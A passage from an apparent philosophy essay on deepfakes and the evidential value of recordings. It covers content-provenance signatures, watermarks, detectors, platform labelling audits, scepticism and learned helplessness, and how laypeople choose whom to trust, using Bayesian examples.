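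2. The camera lists some statements about the file, such as when and with what device it made it, adds the hash, and signs the bundle with a private key, a secret number that only the camera holds. Anyone can check the signature with a matching public key. A certificate from an approved authority links the key to the product that signed.
3. If the photographer edits the picture in a program that supports the standard, the program checks the existing record, notes the result, and signs a new record that includes the old one.
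4. The viewer's app computes the hash again, compares it with the signed one, and checks that the certificate comes from an authority on the coalition's public list. If everything matches, the app shows a badge or icon.

The editing step is the weakest. The finished file usually doesn't contain the original picture, so the viewer's app cannot recompute the original's hash and has to rely on the editing program having checked it. If someone crops the picture in a program that ignores the standard, the record doesn't include the crop, and whoever signs next implicitly vouches for it. Apple (2026) objects that an attacker can break the chain of edits at any point without the viewer being able to tell.

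Apple's own system, Reference Image, which arrived in September 2026 on the iPhone 18 Pro and Pro Max, avoids the chain. Gregory (2026) explains in *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?* that each camera sensor generates its own key in the factory and never releases the private half. When the photographer switches to the special mode, the sensor signs its raw data before any software can alter it. The phone also collects a signed timestamp before and after the shot, so the true time must lie between them. If she later wants a viewable version, the phone sends the raw data to Apple's servers, which check the signature, do the minimum processing and add Apple's signature. She can still edit her ordinary photo, but anything she erases from it remains in the reference version.

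Gregory works for WITNESS, an organisation that helps people use video to defend human rights. He and his colleagues began building tools of this kind about fifteen years ago to protect genuine recordings from denial, partly because people were dismissing real footage from Syria as fake. The bystander also faces the problem of having a genuine recording denied.

Watermarks can instead identify what AI has made. Some generators, such as those that use Google's SynthID, add a faint pattern to images, sound or text as they produce them. People don't notice the pattern, but the company's software can find it. C2PA also uses invisible watermarks, to help an app find a stored copy of a file's provenance record when someone has stripped the record from the file.

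### What a signature or a watermark establishes

A valid C2PA signature shows which product signed the file and that nobody has changed it since. The coalition acknowledges that a signature does not show the scene was real. Someone can display a deepfake on a good screen and photograph it with a signing camera, and the signature will be valid because the camera did take that photograph. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* includes a check that the subject was three-dimensional and not a flat image on a screen. Gregory notes that Apple's technical paper does not specify whether Apple's fraud analysis looks for photographed screens. InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) reports that developers also raised this problem.

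A staged scene, such as the cavalry charges staged in 1898, would pass even Sony's check. Timestamps stop people from passing off old photographs as new, but Apple's system doesn't use location to verify a picture, so a genuine photograph can still circulate with a false caption about where it was taken.

An AI watermark shows that a particular company's generator made or altered the file. The event may still have happened, since someone may have used the generator only to remove a passer-by. Someone who wants to discredit a genuine photograph could also run it through the generator to add the watermark. A missing watermark is very little evidence that a file is genuine, because a faker can choose a generator that doesn't add one.

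In the bribe example, a valid camera signature changes the viewer's belief far more than a missing one. Suppose that 1 in 10 genuine clips carries a valid signature and only 1 in 10,000 fakes does. A signature then multiplies the odds that the clip is genuine by 1,000, raising the probability from 9% to 99%. A missing signature lowers it from 9% to about 8%. But if fakers could get a valid signature on 1 fake in 100 by filming a screen, a signature would raise the probability only to about 50%. Better cryptography would not help, because filming a screen doesn't require breaking it.

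### Adoption and tests in 2025 and 2026

Few cameras sign what they record, and the most secure systems have the narrowest coverage. Apple's works only for photographs from the main camera of its newest Pro phones, and only if the owner turns it on. As of December 2026, Sony signs still images but not video. Neither system would have signed a genuine video of the speech in the fake Zelenskyy clip. Google has built the C2PA standard into its Pixel camera. Sood (2026), in *Google Messages just made it easier to spot AI-edited photos*, describes how Android users can now see the records of photos, videos and audio that people send them by pressing and holding the file, tapping "Info" and looking for a section on how it was made.

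Platforms have been slow to use the signals that AI companies attach. Indicator, a publication on digital deception, tested five platforms twice. For an audit published in October 2025, it posted 516 AI-made images and videos, and the platforms correctly labelled 169, or about a third. For the second audit, in March 2026, it made more than 200 items with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. The table shows how many each platform labelled and how much a missing label should raise the odds that a clip is genuine, assuming the platform never labels genuine clips by mistake.

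| Platform | AI content labelled, March 2026 | Factor for a missing label |
|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | 67% | 3.0 |
| Pinterest | 67% | 3.0 |
| YouTube | about 50% | 2.0 |
| TikTok | about 33% | 1.5 |
| Instagram | 14% (15 of 105) | 1.2 |

These factors are generous, because Indicator used mainstream tools that attach signals. A faker can strip the signals out or use a tool that doesn't attach them, so a missing label is almost no evidence against deliberate fakery. Still, the results suggest that labelling works when companies agree on the signals. The news-industry standards body IPTC reports that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled every item made with OpenAI's models, so everything they missed came from Google's or Meta's tools. TikTok may improve, since it took a seat on C2PA's steering committee in July 2026 (The News International, *TikTok joins C2PA as it expands AI content labeling*,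 2026).

The law now encourages this approach too. Transparency rules in the European Union's AI Act came into force at the beginning of August 2026, according to a note on the legal site Mondaq. Masnick (2026), who covers technology policy at Techdirt, writes that the rules led Anthropic to watermark text its models write. Some AI companies must also offer the public a tool for detecting their output. When Indicator checked thirteen companies that month, seven did not appear to have one.

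### Detectors as one more source to trust

If a file has neither a record nor a watermark, a viewer can still try a detector, which is software trained to find traces of AI that people miss. She then has to judge how reliable the detector is, and its reliability changes as generators improve. Harris (2024), in *AI or Your Lying Eyes*, compares the contest between fakers and detectors to an arms race. An outdated detector misses new fakes and makes them more convincing by classifying them as genuine.

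Suppose a detector catches 95% of fakes and wrongly flags 1% of genuine clips. If it passes the bribe clip, the odds that the clip is genuine rise about 20-fold, and the viewer's confidence should rise from 9% to 67%. If newer generators get half their fakes past the detector, the same result should raise her confidence only to 17%, but nothing on her screen would show that the detector had become less reliable.

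Harris also worries about false alarms, such as software mistaking unusual lighting in a genuine video for a sign of fakery. Genuine videos greatly outnumber deepfakes, so even a tiny error rate mislabels many of them. If 1,000 videos in a million are deepfakes, the detector with the 1% error rate flags 950 of them along with 9,990 genuine ones, and fewer than 1 flag in 10 is correct. This is a strong argument against letting software label everything on a platform, but a much weaker one against a reporter using it to check a clip of a president surrendering, which she already has good reason to suspect.

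Harris also worries about the AI content that labels miss. Experiments with written news found that when some false headlines carried warnings, people thought the false headlines without warnings were more accurate. Viewers who hear that a platform labels AI content may similarly trust unlabelled AI content too much. In Indicator's March test, Instagram left 86% of the AI images unlabelled.

There are still few independent tests outside the laboratory. In August 2026, Indicator found that only one of the detectors it tested correctly identified all the images made by its own company's tool. The 243 tests were too few to give precise error rates, but the task was easy, because a company that can watermark its own images only has to recognise its own mark. A general detector must also recognise output from generators its makers have never seen.

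Harris's most distinctive objection is that detectors threaten epistemic autonomy, a person's control over how she forms her beliefs. She can rely on others and remain autonomous if her choice of whom to rely on reflects her own beliefs and values. But most people know nothing about how a detector works, have little trust in the technology industry, and will sometimes get verdicts that contradict both what they see and their political beliefs. Harris contrasts them with doctors who use diagnostic software, because doctors can learn its principles in their training and their diagnoses are rarely political. Someone who defers to the detector accepts that her own way of judging video is inadequate, and may come to doubt her judgment more widely.

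The objection proves less than Harris wants. Viewers judge video poorly by eye, so some self-doubt is warranted. His preferred alternative, relying on trusted sources, also makes the viewer depend on a process she can't see, such as the work of a newsroom's picture desk. She may feel that choosing a newspaper expresses who she is, but that doesn't make the paper more accurate, and people who choose sources this way often choose badly. Harris considers the loss of autonomy significant but not decisive. His point about political trust is harder to answer, because people who distrust the company behind a detector will ignore its results on the clips that matter most to them.

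### Whose work the viewer now relies on

None of these tools restores recordings to their old standing as near-perceptual evidence. Sensor signatures come closest, because a valid signature is evidence that the process Hopkins describes took place, which a viewer can't tell from the picture. But the viewer has to infer this by assuming that the sensor's key has stayed secret, that Apple certifies only real sensors, and that its servers process the data faithfully. With C2PA, the viewer also relies on the editing software and on the authorities that issue certificates.

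People may stop noticing these assumptions. If Cohen and Meskin are right that photographs had their status because viewers recognised them as a kind of thing that carries information, a familiar badge could acquire the same status, and viewers would believe signed photographs as readily as their grandparents believed prints. Their grandparents also relied on camera makers and film laboratories, so part of the change is that viewers now depend on fewer organisations. A flaw in one company's signing system could affect millions of pictures at once, while no single failure could have made every film photograph doubtful. Laas notes that a centralised system has a single point of failure and concentrates power, and may therefore have to meet higher standards before people can justifiably trust it.

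Defenders can reply that outsiders can inspect a signing system and its operator can revoke what it has signed, but nobody can do either with an anonymous poster. C2PA (2025) describes a programme that requires makers of cameras and software to sign a legal agreement and supply evidence that their products meet its requirements. The programme publishes a list of the products that pass, and each certificate records how secure the product is. According to passages quoted in *Apple Reference Image* (Tsai, 2026), Apple lets outside experts examine the software that processes its images, and it can revoke a single photograph or everything from one sensor.

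The reply is a good one, and independent security research supports it. Because C2PA's specifications are public, researchers could analyse its core protocols mathematically, and they concluded that the specifications fail to achieve their claimed security goals. This is also a reason not to put much weight on the badge until the coalition has fixed the faults.

Auditing has limits too. Laas accepts that a closed system could earn trust through regular independent audits, but he adds that the auditors' trustworthiness can also be questioned, as can that of the experts who read open code. Hardwig's layman has the same problem when he checks one expert by asking another. Some parts of a system may also stay secret. Apple keeps private the AI model that scores whether raw data looks like the output of its sensors, and it can revoke all of a sensor's photographs based on those scores. Gregory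 finds the secrecy defensible because publishing the model would help attackers, but outsiders cannot check whether a revocation was fair.

An audit also shows, at most, that a signature is sound. To judge whether someone staged the scene, the viewer still needs to know something about the person who took the picture.

### Witnesses who cannot or dare not sign

Signatures would help unknown witnesses most, but they could also make some of them less credible than they are now. A missing signature means little today because most genuine recordings lack one. If 95% of genuine clips were signed, a missing signature would lower the probability that the bribe clip is genuine from 9% to about 0.5%. C2PA answers "Maybe" when asked whether people should distrust media without its records, and explains that it does not intend to create two tiers of media. But near-universal signing would make unsigned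 files less credible, whatever C2PA intends. The World Privacy Forum, a privacy research group, also warns that the absence of C2PA data can count against a file.

Some witnesses will lack a signature because they own an older phone, and others will have good reason to avoid one. WITNESS's *C2PA Content Credentials and the Surveillance Risk* describes a hypothetical documentary filmmaker whose editing software attaches her account name to every file by default. When she films managers confronting workers who are trying to organise and sends the clip anonymously to a press freedom group abroad, her name goes with it. In extracts that Masnick reproduces, WITNESS adds that a state could collect many harmless-looking records and use their times and places to map an activist photographer's movements over months. A government could also, without changing the standard, require journalists to register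 their identity before their work can carry a verified record.

Photographers can sign recordings without revealing who they are. C2PA makes identity optional. In one of its examples, which is close to the bystander's case, someone films police violence at a protest, and a human rights organisation removes the details about her while keeping the record valid. Apple goes further by putting the same signature on every Reference Image, so that outsiders can't tell whether two pictures came from one phone. Developers quoted by InfoQ point out that this anonymity depends on Apple's cloud, and a protester may not want to rely for her safety on a company that has to obey governments.

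How much a missing signature counts against a clip should therefore depend on who might have filmed it. When nearly every phone signs its recordings, a viewer can reasonably be suspicious of an unsigned clip of a street accident in a safe country. A missing signature should count much less against a protest video, since many honest protesters would have switched signing off. Fakers will exploit this by posing as frightened protesters. An unsigned protest video will then be about as weak evidence as any anonymous clip is now, and someone will still have to find and question the witness.

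## The view that it is reasonable to withhold belief

An unsigned protest video may circulate for days before anyone finds and questions the person who filmed it, and often nobody ever does. A viewer who doesn't want to guess can withhold belief. Sceptics have advised this since antiquity, but most people ignore the advice because the usual reasons for it, such as the possibility that life is a dream, seem so remote. The advice is harder to dismiss when it concerns recordings, because deepfakes are a realistic possibility.

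### The case for suspending judgement

Diamantis and colleagues build the strongest version of the argument for withholding belief, although they reject its conclusion. They call the position digital media scepticism, and begin by asking why scepticism about the senses does not persuade most philosophers.

Evidentialists, who think a belief is justified if the believer has enough evidence for it, usually answer Descartes's idea of a demon who deceives people about the world in one of two ways. Dogmatists hold that seeing a red stop sign justifies believing that the sign is there unless some specific evidence counts against it, and there is no evidence of a demon. Others argue that a real world explains people's experience better than a demon would. Stop signs look red every day and to nearly everyone, and people who stop at them live longer. To explain this, the demon theory has to assume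 that the demon has unusual motives for making experience so consistent.

Neither answer works for recordings. Evidence that deepfakes exist defeats the default trust that dogmatists rely on, and forgery is often a good explanation of why a clip exists, since people who want to win elections or lawsuits have obvious motives to forge clips.

Reliabilists think a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. Many of them reply to Descartes that a world in which a demon deceives us is so unlike ours that our everyday beliefs could not easily have been false. Diamantis and colleagues contrast this with the case of Tina, who is at a rave where hallucinogens are plentiful and thinks she sees her favourite band. She could easily have taken one and mistaken a second-rate cover band for the real one, so she doesn't know that her favourite band is playing, even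 if it is. Someone who relies on video alone is in Tina's position. Rini similarly compares losing faith in recordings to suspecting that someone has put a hallucinogen in the city's water.

Daily Philosophy argues that a few deepfakes would be enough to justify general distrust if they made the news by costing a politician an election or an innocent person his job. This goes too far, because famous cases show that people can and do make convincing fakes, but a viewer also needs to know how often people fake the kind of event she is looking at. *Conceptual and moral ambiguities of deepfakes* gives the sceptic better support. It argues that people had good reason to doubt pictures and written accounts before photography, so doubting all images again would be a return to an old attitude.

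The argument of Diamantis and colleagues depends on two assumptions. The first is that deepest fakes, which are free and undetectable, are plentiful. The second is that the viewer is somewhere like a courtroom, where people have strong motives to deceive and little reason to trust one another. Fake short clips of everyday scenes already come close to meeting the first assumption. The second fits the surrender clip but hardly applies to a cousin's wedding video.

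Even when both assumptions hold, the argument shows only that a video cannot justify a belief by itself. It supports withholding belief only if the viewer has no other evidence. Diamantis and colleagues imagine a woman who films her dog doing a trick and accidentally records two cars colliding in the background. She has no connection with either driver. She testifies that she was watching the dog, that she used her phone's default settings, and that the video looks the same now as when she filmed it. She also hands over the phone with the file still on it. Although anyone could generate such a scene from a line of text, a stranger would have no reason to generate it, save it on her phone and then lie about it under oath, so it is reasonable to believe what the video shows.

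Descartes's doubter has no such checks. *Skepticism and the Digital Information Environment* argues that the differences between scepticism about recordings and scepticism about the senses suggest ways to solve the problem.

Diamantis and colleagues mention a further puzzle. People learn about deepfakes largely from digital media, so trusting digital media gives them a reason to distrust it. A total sceptic would therefore have to doubt the reports that made her sceptical. She can escape the puzzle by typing a description into a video generator and seeing for herself what it produces.

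The sceptic is therefore right about clips that a viewer knows nothing about. The viewer still has to decide what to do with them, since she cannot investigate most of the clips she sees.

### Two kinds of learned helplessness

One response is to stop trying to assess recordings. Two writers have called this epistemic learned helplessness, but they disagree about whether it is good.

Scott Alexander (2013) defends this view in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, which he reposted with slight edits on his blog, Slate Star Codex, in 2019. A friend had complained that people lack the skill of accepting a conclusion when given a valid argument for it. Alexander agreed at first, then decided that this skill would be disastrous for most people.

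His reason was his experience reading Immanuel Velikovsky's *Ages in Chaos*, a work of pseudohistory, when he was young. It seemed obviously correct. Then he read the rebuttals, which seemed so obviously correct that he couldn't believe he had been fooled, and then the replies to the rebuttals, which convinced him again. After several more rounds he tried other cranks. Some were nearly as persuasive as Velikovsky, but their theories contradicted one another. The story of Noah's flood, for example, could not commemorate both the loss of Atlantis and a shift in the planet's orbit. He concluded that he was gullible about ancient history and decided to believe the professors of archaeology. If someone now offers him a brilliant argument that they are wrong, he will agree that it makes complete sense but will not change his mind.

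Alexander says that if false arguments sound as convincing as true ones, the correct Bayesian action is to keep the opinion he had before. How convincing an argument sounds is then no evidence either way, which in the terms used for recordings means the likelihood ratio is 1.

The same reasoning applies to how real a clip looks. In Xue's experiment, a viewer's judgment that a clip looked real had a likelihood ratio of only about 1.6, so she loses little by ignoring that impression. But the clip's existence is separate evidence, and in the bribe example it still had a likelihood ratio of 10 after fakes became easy to make. Alexander's rule gives her a reason to disregard how convincing the footage looks, but not to ignore the clip's existence.

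Rini uses the phrase for a harm she expects from a flood of conflicting videos. She writes that once authoritarian governments have filled information channels with obvious garbage, people stop assessing what they see and believe whatever fits their worldview. The propagandists don't need anyone to accept a particular falsehood, as long as people no longer trust any source.

Alexander, like the public Rini describes, has stopped weighing arguments or evidence, but he still thinks about who is likely to be right. He accepts the archaeologists' view because he has good reason to think they know more than he does. He praises doctors for similarly ignoring exciting new studies, many of which are wrong, and waiting for organisations that review the research to report what it shows. Rini's public cannot do this because it no longer trusts any such organisation.

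The contrast is less sharp for the ordinary person Alexander has in mind. Alexander trusts his own reason on most subjects, but thinks that uneducated people shouldn't trust theirs, because any politician or con man could talk them into anything. Their defence is to reject every belief that sounds "weird", which also keeps them from correcting mistakes they already hold. He admits that in some circles it sounds weird to say that astrology doesn't work. Someone in such a circle who follows his advice will go on believing in astrology, much as Rini's helpless citizen goes on believing what suits her.

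The term comes from experiments on animals. In 1967 Bruce Overmier and Martin Seligman reported that animals given unavoidable shocks later waited passively for shocks to end, even when they could have jumped to safety. The original explanation was that the animals had learned that nothing they did made any difference. According to *Trauma-Informed Design of Supported Housing*, a review of research, people exposed to inescapable loud noise also became passive, and the theory became a leading explanation of depression.

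Seligman and his collaborators have since reversed this explanation. Baratta, Seligman and Maier (2023) write in *From helplessness to controllability* that prolonged exposure to something unpleasant is enough to produce the passivity, because it strongly activates brainstem cells that release serotonin. If the animal can control what is happening, circuits in the prefrontal cortex detect this and reduce the response. The animal therefore starts out helpless and learns that it has control.

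Alexander and Rini borrowed the term "learned helplessness", and experiments on shocked animals are poor evidence about news audiences. But if the comparison holds, the revised theory suggests that a public overwhelmed by fakes won't recover just because fakes become less common. People would also need to find, repeatedly, that checking a clip gets them to the right answer.

### Suspension, cynicism and prior opinion

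Some people who refuse to believe a clip have suspended judgement about it. They leave open whether it is genuine and would change their minds if a reporter traced the person who filmed it. They can still have an opinion about the event. Someone who thought there was a 1% chance that Zelenskyy would order a surrender, and who sets aside a clip of him doing so, still thinks the chance is 1%, so she firmly disbelieves what the clip shows while suspending judgement about whether it is genuine.

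Matthews (2022), in *Deepfakes, Intellectual Cynics, and the Cultivation of Digital Sensibility*, argues that deepfakes encourage intellectual cynicism, which he classes as an epistemic vice, a bad habit of thinking. Matthews and Kidd, in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Deepfakes*, describe a mild form and a strong one. Mild cynics don't consider whether an online video might be a good source. Strong cynics leap to conclusions about videos in general.

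Cynicism can look like good judgement because a cynic is often right. When faking was easy in the bribe example, only 50 of the 545 clips were genuine, so a cynic who called them all fake would be right 91% of the time. He goes wrong when he also dismisses wedding videos, football matches and footage from a broadcaster's own crew as fake, or when a newsroom confirms one of the 50 genuine clips and he decides that the newsroom is part of the fraud.

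Matthews thinks people can partly offset cynicism by training what he calls a digital sensibility, a calibrated sensitivity to the merits and faults of online content. Calibration matters because a viewer who simply becomes more suspicious is moving towards cynicism. The name may mislead, since it suggests learning to spot fakes by eye, which is a losing strategy as generators improve. A viewer can still learn which kinds of event people fake and which channels check what they publish.

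Matthews and Kidd also consider whether deepfakes turn some vices into virtues. They cite the philosopher Heather Battaly, who argues that closed-mindedness can be a virtue in an environment full of falsehoods, because it protects the few true beliefs a person has. This is close to Alexander's defence and has the same weakness. Closed-mindedness protects false beliefs equally well, and the person who holds them cannot tell that they are false.

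Someone who updates on weak evidence will end up close to her original opinion. Suppose one person thinks there is a 20% chance that a politician took a bribe, and another thinks there is an 80% chance. They see the same clip and agree on its likelihood ratio. The table shows what each should then believe.

| Likelihood ratio of the clip | Person who starts at 20% | Person who starts at 80% |
|---|---|---|
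| 500 | 99.2% | 99.95% |
| 10 | 71% | 98% |
| 1.5 | 27% | 86% |
| 1 | 20% | 80% |

When recordings were strong evidence, one clip could settle the disagreement. A clip with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 leaves the two people nearly as far apart as before, though neither has made a mistake in weighing it. One of them may have started from a poorly founded opinion, but the clip is no longer strong enough evidence to show which. The sceptical person would need 15 independent clips of this strength to pass 99% confidence, and clips from anonymous accounts are seldom independent.

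The two can even move further apart if they disagree about who makes fakes. Suppose the person at 20% thinks the politician's enemies are forging clips and gives this one a likelihood ratio of 1.2, while the person at 80% doubts that anyone would bother and gives it a ratio of 5. The first moves to 23% and the second to 95%. Each has applied Bayes' theorem correctly to what he believes about forgers, though an outsider might accuse both of seeing what they want to see.

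Rini's helpless citizen believes whatever suits her, which is different from falling back on her prior opinion. Suppose she leans slightly towards thinking the politician guilty, at 55%, and sees ten independent clips that incriminate him and ten that clear him, each with a likelihood ratio of 1.5. If she weighs them all, they cancel out and she stays at 55%, as she would if she ignored them all. But if she accepts the ten that agree with her and dismisses the rest as fakes, she ends at almost 99%, with no good reason for the added confidence. So a sign that a public has become helpless in Rini's sense is that its members grow surer while the evidence gets worse.

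### What it costs to believe less

A person who never believes recordings will never be deceived by one. Rini calls this attitude Spartan, because it restricts people to nearly infallible sources and would deprive them of a great deal of useful information. The bribe example, with its 10,000 politicians, shows roughly how much. Suppose that an outlet receives all 545 clips and runs 60% of the genuine ones and 2% of the fakes.

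| Policy | Genuine clips believed | Fakes believed | Genuine clips missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Believe every clip | 50 | 495 | 0 |
| Believe clips that one outlet runs | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| Believe clips that two outlets run after separate checks | 18 | fewer than 1 | 32 |
| Believe no clip | 0 | 0 | 50 |

Believing nothing is clearly better than believing everything. It is also better than trusting a single outlet, but only for someone who thinks a false accusation is more than three times as bad as a missed bribe. Even that person should usually prefer to wait for two outlets to confirm a clip, unless she thinks a false accusation is about 90 times as bad. Withholding all belief is therefore hard to defend as long as some source does better than chance at telling genuine clips from fakes.

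Matthews and Kidd also call suspension "a counsel of despair", because the habit may leave people less able and less willing to judge correctly even when they have good evidence. They give no evidence that this happens, but it is plausible that people who rarely check anything get worse at checking.

Much of the harm falls on the people whom recordings would have helped. Suppose a viewer thinks there is a 5% chance that a police officer beat a man without cause, and then sees a bystander's clip of the beating. If she thinks such a clip is 500 times more likely to appear when the beating happened than when it didn't, her estimate rises to 96%. If she thinks it is only 1.5 times more likely, her estimate rises to 7%, and if she sets the clip aside, it stays at 5%. Her caution feels neutral to her, but she still believes the officer's account. Rini notes that in the nineteenth century members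 of marginalised groups were especially vulnerable to what the philosopher Miranda Fricker calls testimonial injustice, in which prejudice leads listeners to give a speaker less credit than she deserves. Smartphone videos of police brutality against Black people in the United States gave some members of these groups a way to confront a public that didn't believe them.

General distrust also harms falsely accused people. Footage helped clear Prince William over his supposed remark about Africa and Asia, but Daily Philosophy points out that no video could have saved his reputation if people distrusted all recordings.

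Withholding belief should help the victims of deepfakes, but it doesn't protect them fully. Rini reports that in 2018 someone asked a Reddit forum to make a fake gay sex video of Ramzan Kadyrov, the Chechen leader, who had reportedly ordered the execution of gay people. The person thought the video would ruin Kadyrov even though everyone would know it was fake. Nobody seems to have made the video, so the prediction is untested, but people who make sexual deepfakes of private individuals can rely on the same effect.

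A voter has a different problem, because she has to act even if she suspends judgement. Suppose she initially thinks there is a 1% chance that a candidate takes bribes, and that electing a corrupt politician is 20 times as bad as rejecting an honest one. She should then vote against him if the probability that he is corrupt exceeds 1 in 21, or about 5%. The bribe clip, with a likelihood ratio of 10, raises that probability to 9%, so she should vote against him even though she thinks the clip is probably fake. If she ignores the clip, she will vote for him, and if she stays at home, she helps whoever is ahead.

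This is awkward because a faker can then defeat an honest candidate with a clip that nobody believes. Such voters reject about ten honest politicians for every corrupt one. Each voter's choice is defensible by her own values, but these choices together reward the fakers. If the fakers respond by making a little more than twice as many clips, the ratio falls below 5 and the voter should no longer let a clip change her vote, so genuine clips lose their effect too.

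### Withholding by rule

A rule of ignoring clips whose source nobody can identify can work better than judging each clip on its merits. If voters were widely known to follow this rule, fakers would have less reason to make such clips, and the clips that remained would be better evidence. A voter benefits from the rule only if many others follow it, because one person's restraint wouldn't deter fakers.

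A rule of ignoring anonymous clips but still believing sources that check their material also gives propagandists who flood the channels less of what they want. They succeed when distrust spreads from anonymous accounts to newspapers, courts and everyone else. Under this rule, the public gives up only the channel that was already flooded. If people withhold belief from every source, the propagandists get everything they wanted without having to persuade anyone that a particular source is bad.

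Diamantis and colleagues think people have already made this kind of adjustment for written text. People could once generally trust a passer-by who told them where to find the best burger in town. Then online trolls, who faced no consequences for lying, began to post falsehoods for clicks or attention. Readers learned not to believe a statement just because it was on the internet, and began to ask who had made it and why. Diamantis and colleagues expect viewers to do the same with video, and they suggest asking, for example, whether the content is too bizarre to be true, whether other sources confirm it, and whether the viewer is calm. Their account of the last thirty years is hopeful, because not everyone has adjusted. They mention an uncle who angrily insists at Thanksgiving on something he read in a forum.

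Questions of this kind help only if the viewer remembers to ask them. In *The First Week I Fell for Political Deepfakes Twice*, Satta (2026), a philosopher who works on epistemology, describes being fooled twice in a week. He concludes that individuals should be careful, but that their care probably won't be enough and people also need to build a better information environment. One case proves little about other people, but it does suggest that expertise in epistemology doesn't make a person alert while scrolling. A flat rule, such as never sharing a political clip on the day it appears, takes less attention to follow.

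Waiting is especially useful when more evidence is coming. The surrender clip raised the viewer's confidence that the order was real only from 1% to about 3%. Suppose, as before, that other broadcasters would have a 99% chance of reporting the order within the hour if it were real, and a 1% chance of reporting it by mistake if it were fake. After an hour, the viewer will be about 75% confident if they report it and about 0.03% confident if they don't. Waiting does her little harm, since she could have done little about the order in that hour anyway.

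A Ukrainian soldier who saw the clip could not wait an hour before deciding whether to fire, but he could ignore it and keep obeying his commanders, who would have told him if the order were real. Withholding belief does little harm when there is a sensible thing to do in the meantime. It does much more harm on the eve of an election, when there may be no time to corroborate a genuine clip and fakers have good reason to release their own.

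Waiting is also little help with a clip that nobody else is likely to confirm, such as one phone's recording of a remark in a private room, or the bystander's video if no newsroom has taken it up.

Rules of this kind work only if some people don't follow them. Alexander concedes a similar point about arguments. He thinks people without learned helplessness are more likely to become terrorists or followers of Velikovsky, but are also the only ones who can discover that something everybody takes for granted is wrong. If every editor ignored clips from unknown sources, no source would ever become known. Most viewers can reasonably leave the bystander's video alone until somebody has spoken to her and to the man the officer beat. Reporters, lawyers and police investigators can't, because viewers rely on them to investigate.

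## Choosing whom to trust without recordings to check them

When reporters and investigators trace a clip, the public has to decide whether to believe their findings. Doubters could once ask for the recording. If a recording is now only as trustworthy as the person who supplies it, every check on a speaker seems to depend on another speaker. The main answers to deepfakes differ most on this point. Rini fears that strangers' testimony loses much of its support, Harris tells people to rely on sources that have earned their trust, and Habgood-Coote suspects that people always checked speakers mainly against one another. Which is right depends on whether anyone can establish a speaker's reliability without already trusting another speaker.

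If nobody can choose whom to trust without recordings, the result is what the Reuters Institute (2026), a journalism research centre at Oxford, calls epistemic nihilism, the view that people cannot trust any source of knowledge.

### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

Philosophers faced a similar problem before deepfakes. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a layperson can choose between two experts who contradict each other when she cannot judge the subject herself. He argues, against Hardwig's claim that a layperson's trust in experts is blind, that she can have reasons to think one expert is better placed than the other, even though she lacks the experts' own reasons. Suppose someone resting in a parked car with her eyes closed hears a man describe the passing traffic. She may reasonably believe him until she opens her eyes and sees that he is wearing a blindfold, which gives her reason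 to doubt his description.

Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that a layperson might have:

1. the arguments that the experts give for their own views and against each other's
2. the agreement of other experts with one side or the other
3. appraisals of the experts by people qualified to judge them, including degrees and licences
4. the experts' interests and biases
5. the experts' track records

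Experts' arguments are of limited use to a layperson, because she usually can't tell whether their premises are true. She can notice that one expert answers every objection while the other never does, and Goldman counts this as some evidence of greater expertise. He puts little weight on how quickly and smoothly an expert replies, since well-coached witnesses can also reply that way. Anyone with a chatbot can now get a fluent reply to any objection, so even a complete set of answers is weaker evidence than it was when Goldman wrote in 2001.

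*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* proposes giving up Goldman's problem of how laypeople can choose between rival experts, and doubts that laypeople in such cases will reliably reach better justified judgements. This doubt is strongest for technical disputes. Choosing between witnesses is often easier, as Goldman's own comparison with a juror shows. A juror who hears two conflicting eyewitnesses has no opinion about the crime, but he can learn whether each witness was really there and how good her eyesight is, and he needs no special training to understand the answers.

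### Which of the five still work

If people can no longer rely on recordings, agreement among sources loses the most value as evidence. A reader who finds 300 online accounts confirming a story cannot tell whether 300 people are behind them. Harris describes trolls who post under invented identities, automated accounts with fake biographies, and "cyborgs", which are accounts that a person and a program run together. Such accounts both spread fakes and vouch for them, so a reader who checks a doubtful clip by reading the replies may be relying on the people who made it.

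Qualifications are easier to check without recordings, because a reader can ask the university or licensing body that granted them. The reader still relies on testimony, but from a body with no stake in the dispute. A source's interests are easier still to check. Anyone can work out who would gain if people believed that a president had surrendered, whether or not a video of the surrender is real.

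Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of whom to trust. He argues that a layperson can check an expert's record even in a subject she can't judge, because a claim that is beyond her at one time can be obvious to her later. In 2000, only people who understood astronomy could say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. On that day, anyone there will be able to see whether it happens. A layperson who sees someone repeatedly get such predictions right can infer that he has a method, even if she doesn't know what it is. She can infer the same about a mechanic whose repairs work.

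Most news never becomes obvious in this way to its readers. A reader in Lisbon believes that her newspaper reported a distant war accurately because other newspapers, and the footage they showed, agreed with it. If she now doubts the footage, she seems to be checking testimony against testimony. But she can start with the newspaper's other reports, such as that a bridge will close on Monday, a storm is coming, a local factory is about to lay people off or her bank has changed its charges. She or someone she knows well will find out, without recordings, whether these reports were true.

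Goldman explains how a layperson might extend her trust beyond the experts whom laypeople have verified. Those experts train others and can say who else is competent, so she can come to trust people she could never test herself. This trust weakens with each added link. If each person in a chain of five is independently right 90% of the time about whether the next is reliable, the chance that all five are right is only about 59%.

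A government's propaganda channel may report bridge closures accurately, because it gains nothing by lying about them, and still lie about a war. A good record on dull matters is evidence of competence, but only weak evidence of honesty where the source has something to gain. The most useful record is therefore one on matters where the truth was inconvenient for the source, such as a party newspaper's early reports of its own party's scandals.

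### One voice, two voices and a copy

A simple model helps to compare these kinds of evidence. Bovens and Hartmann (2002), in *Bayesian Networks and the Problem of Unreliable Instruments*, developed it for scientific instruments, but it applies equally well to witnesses. A source is either fully reliable, in which case it reports truly, or a randomiser, whose reports have nothing to do with the truth. The hearer doesn't know which. Let *r* be the probability that the source is reliable, and *a* the probability that a randomiser says "yes". If the hearer asks directly whether a claim is true, then

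P(yes | true) = r + (1 − r)a, and P(yes | false) = (1 − r)a.

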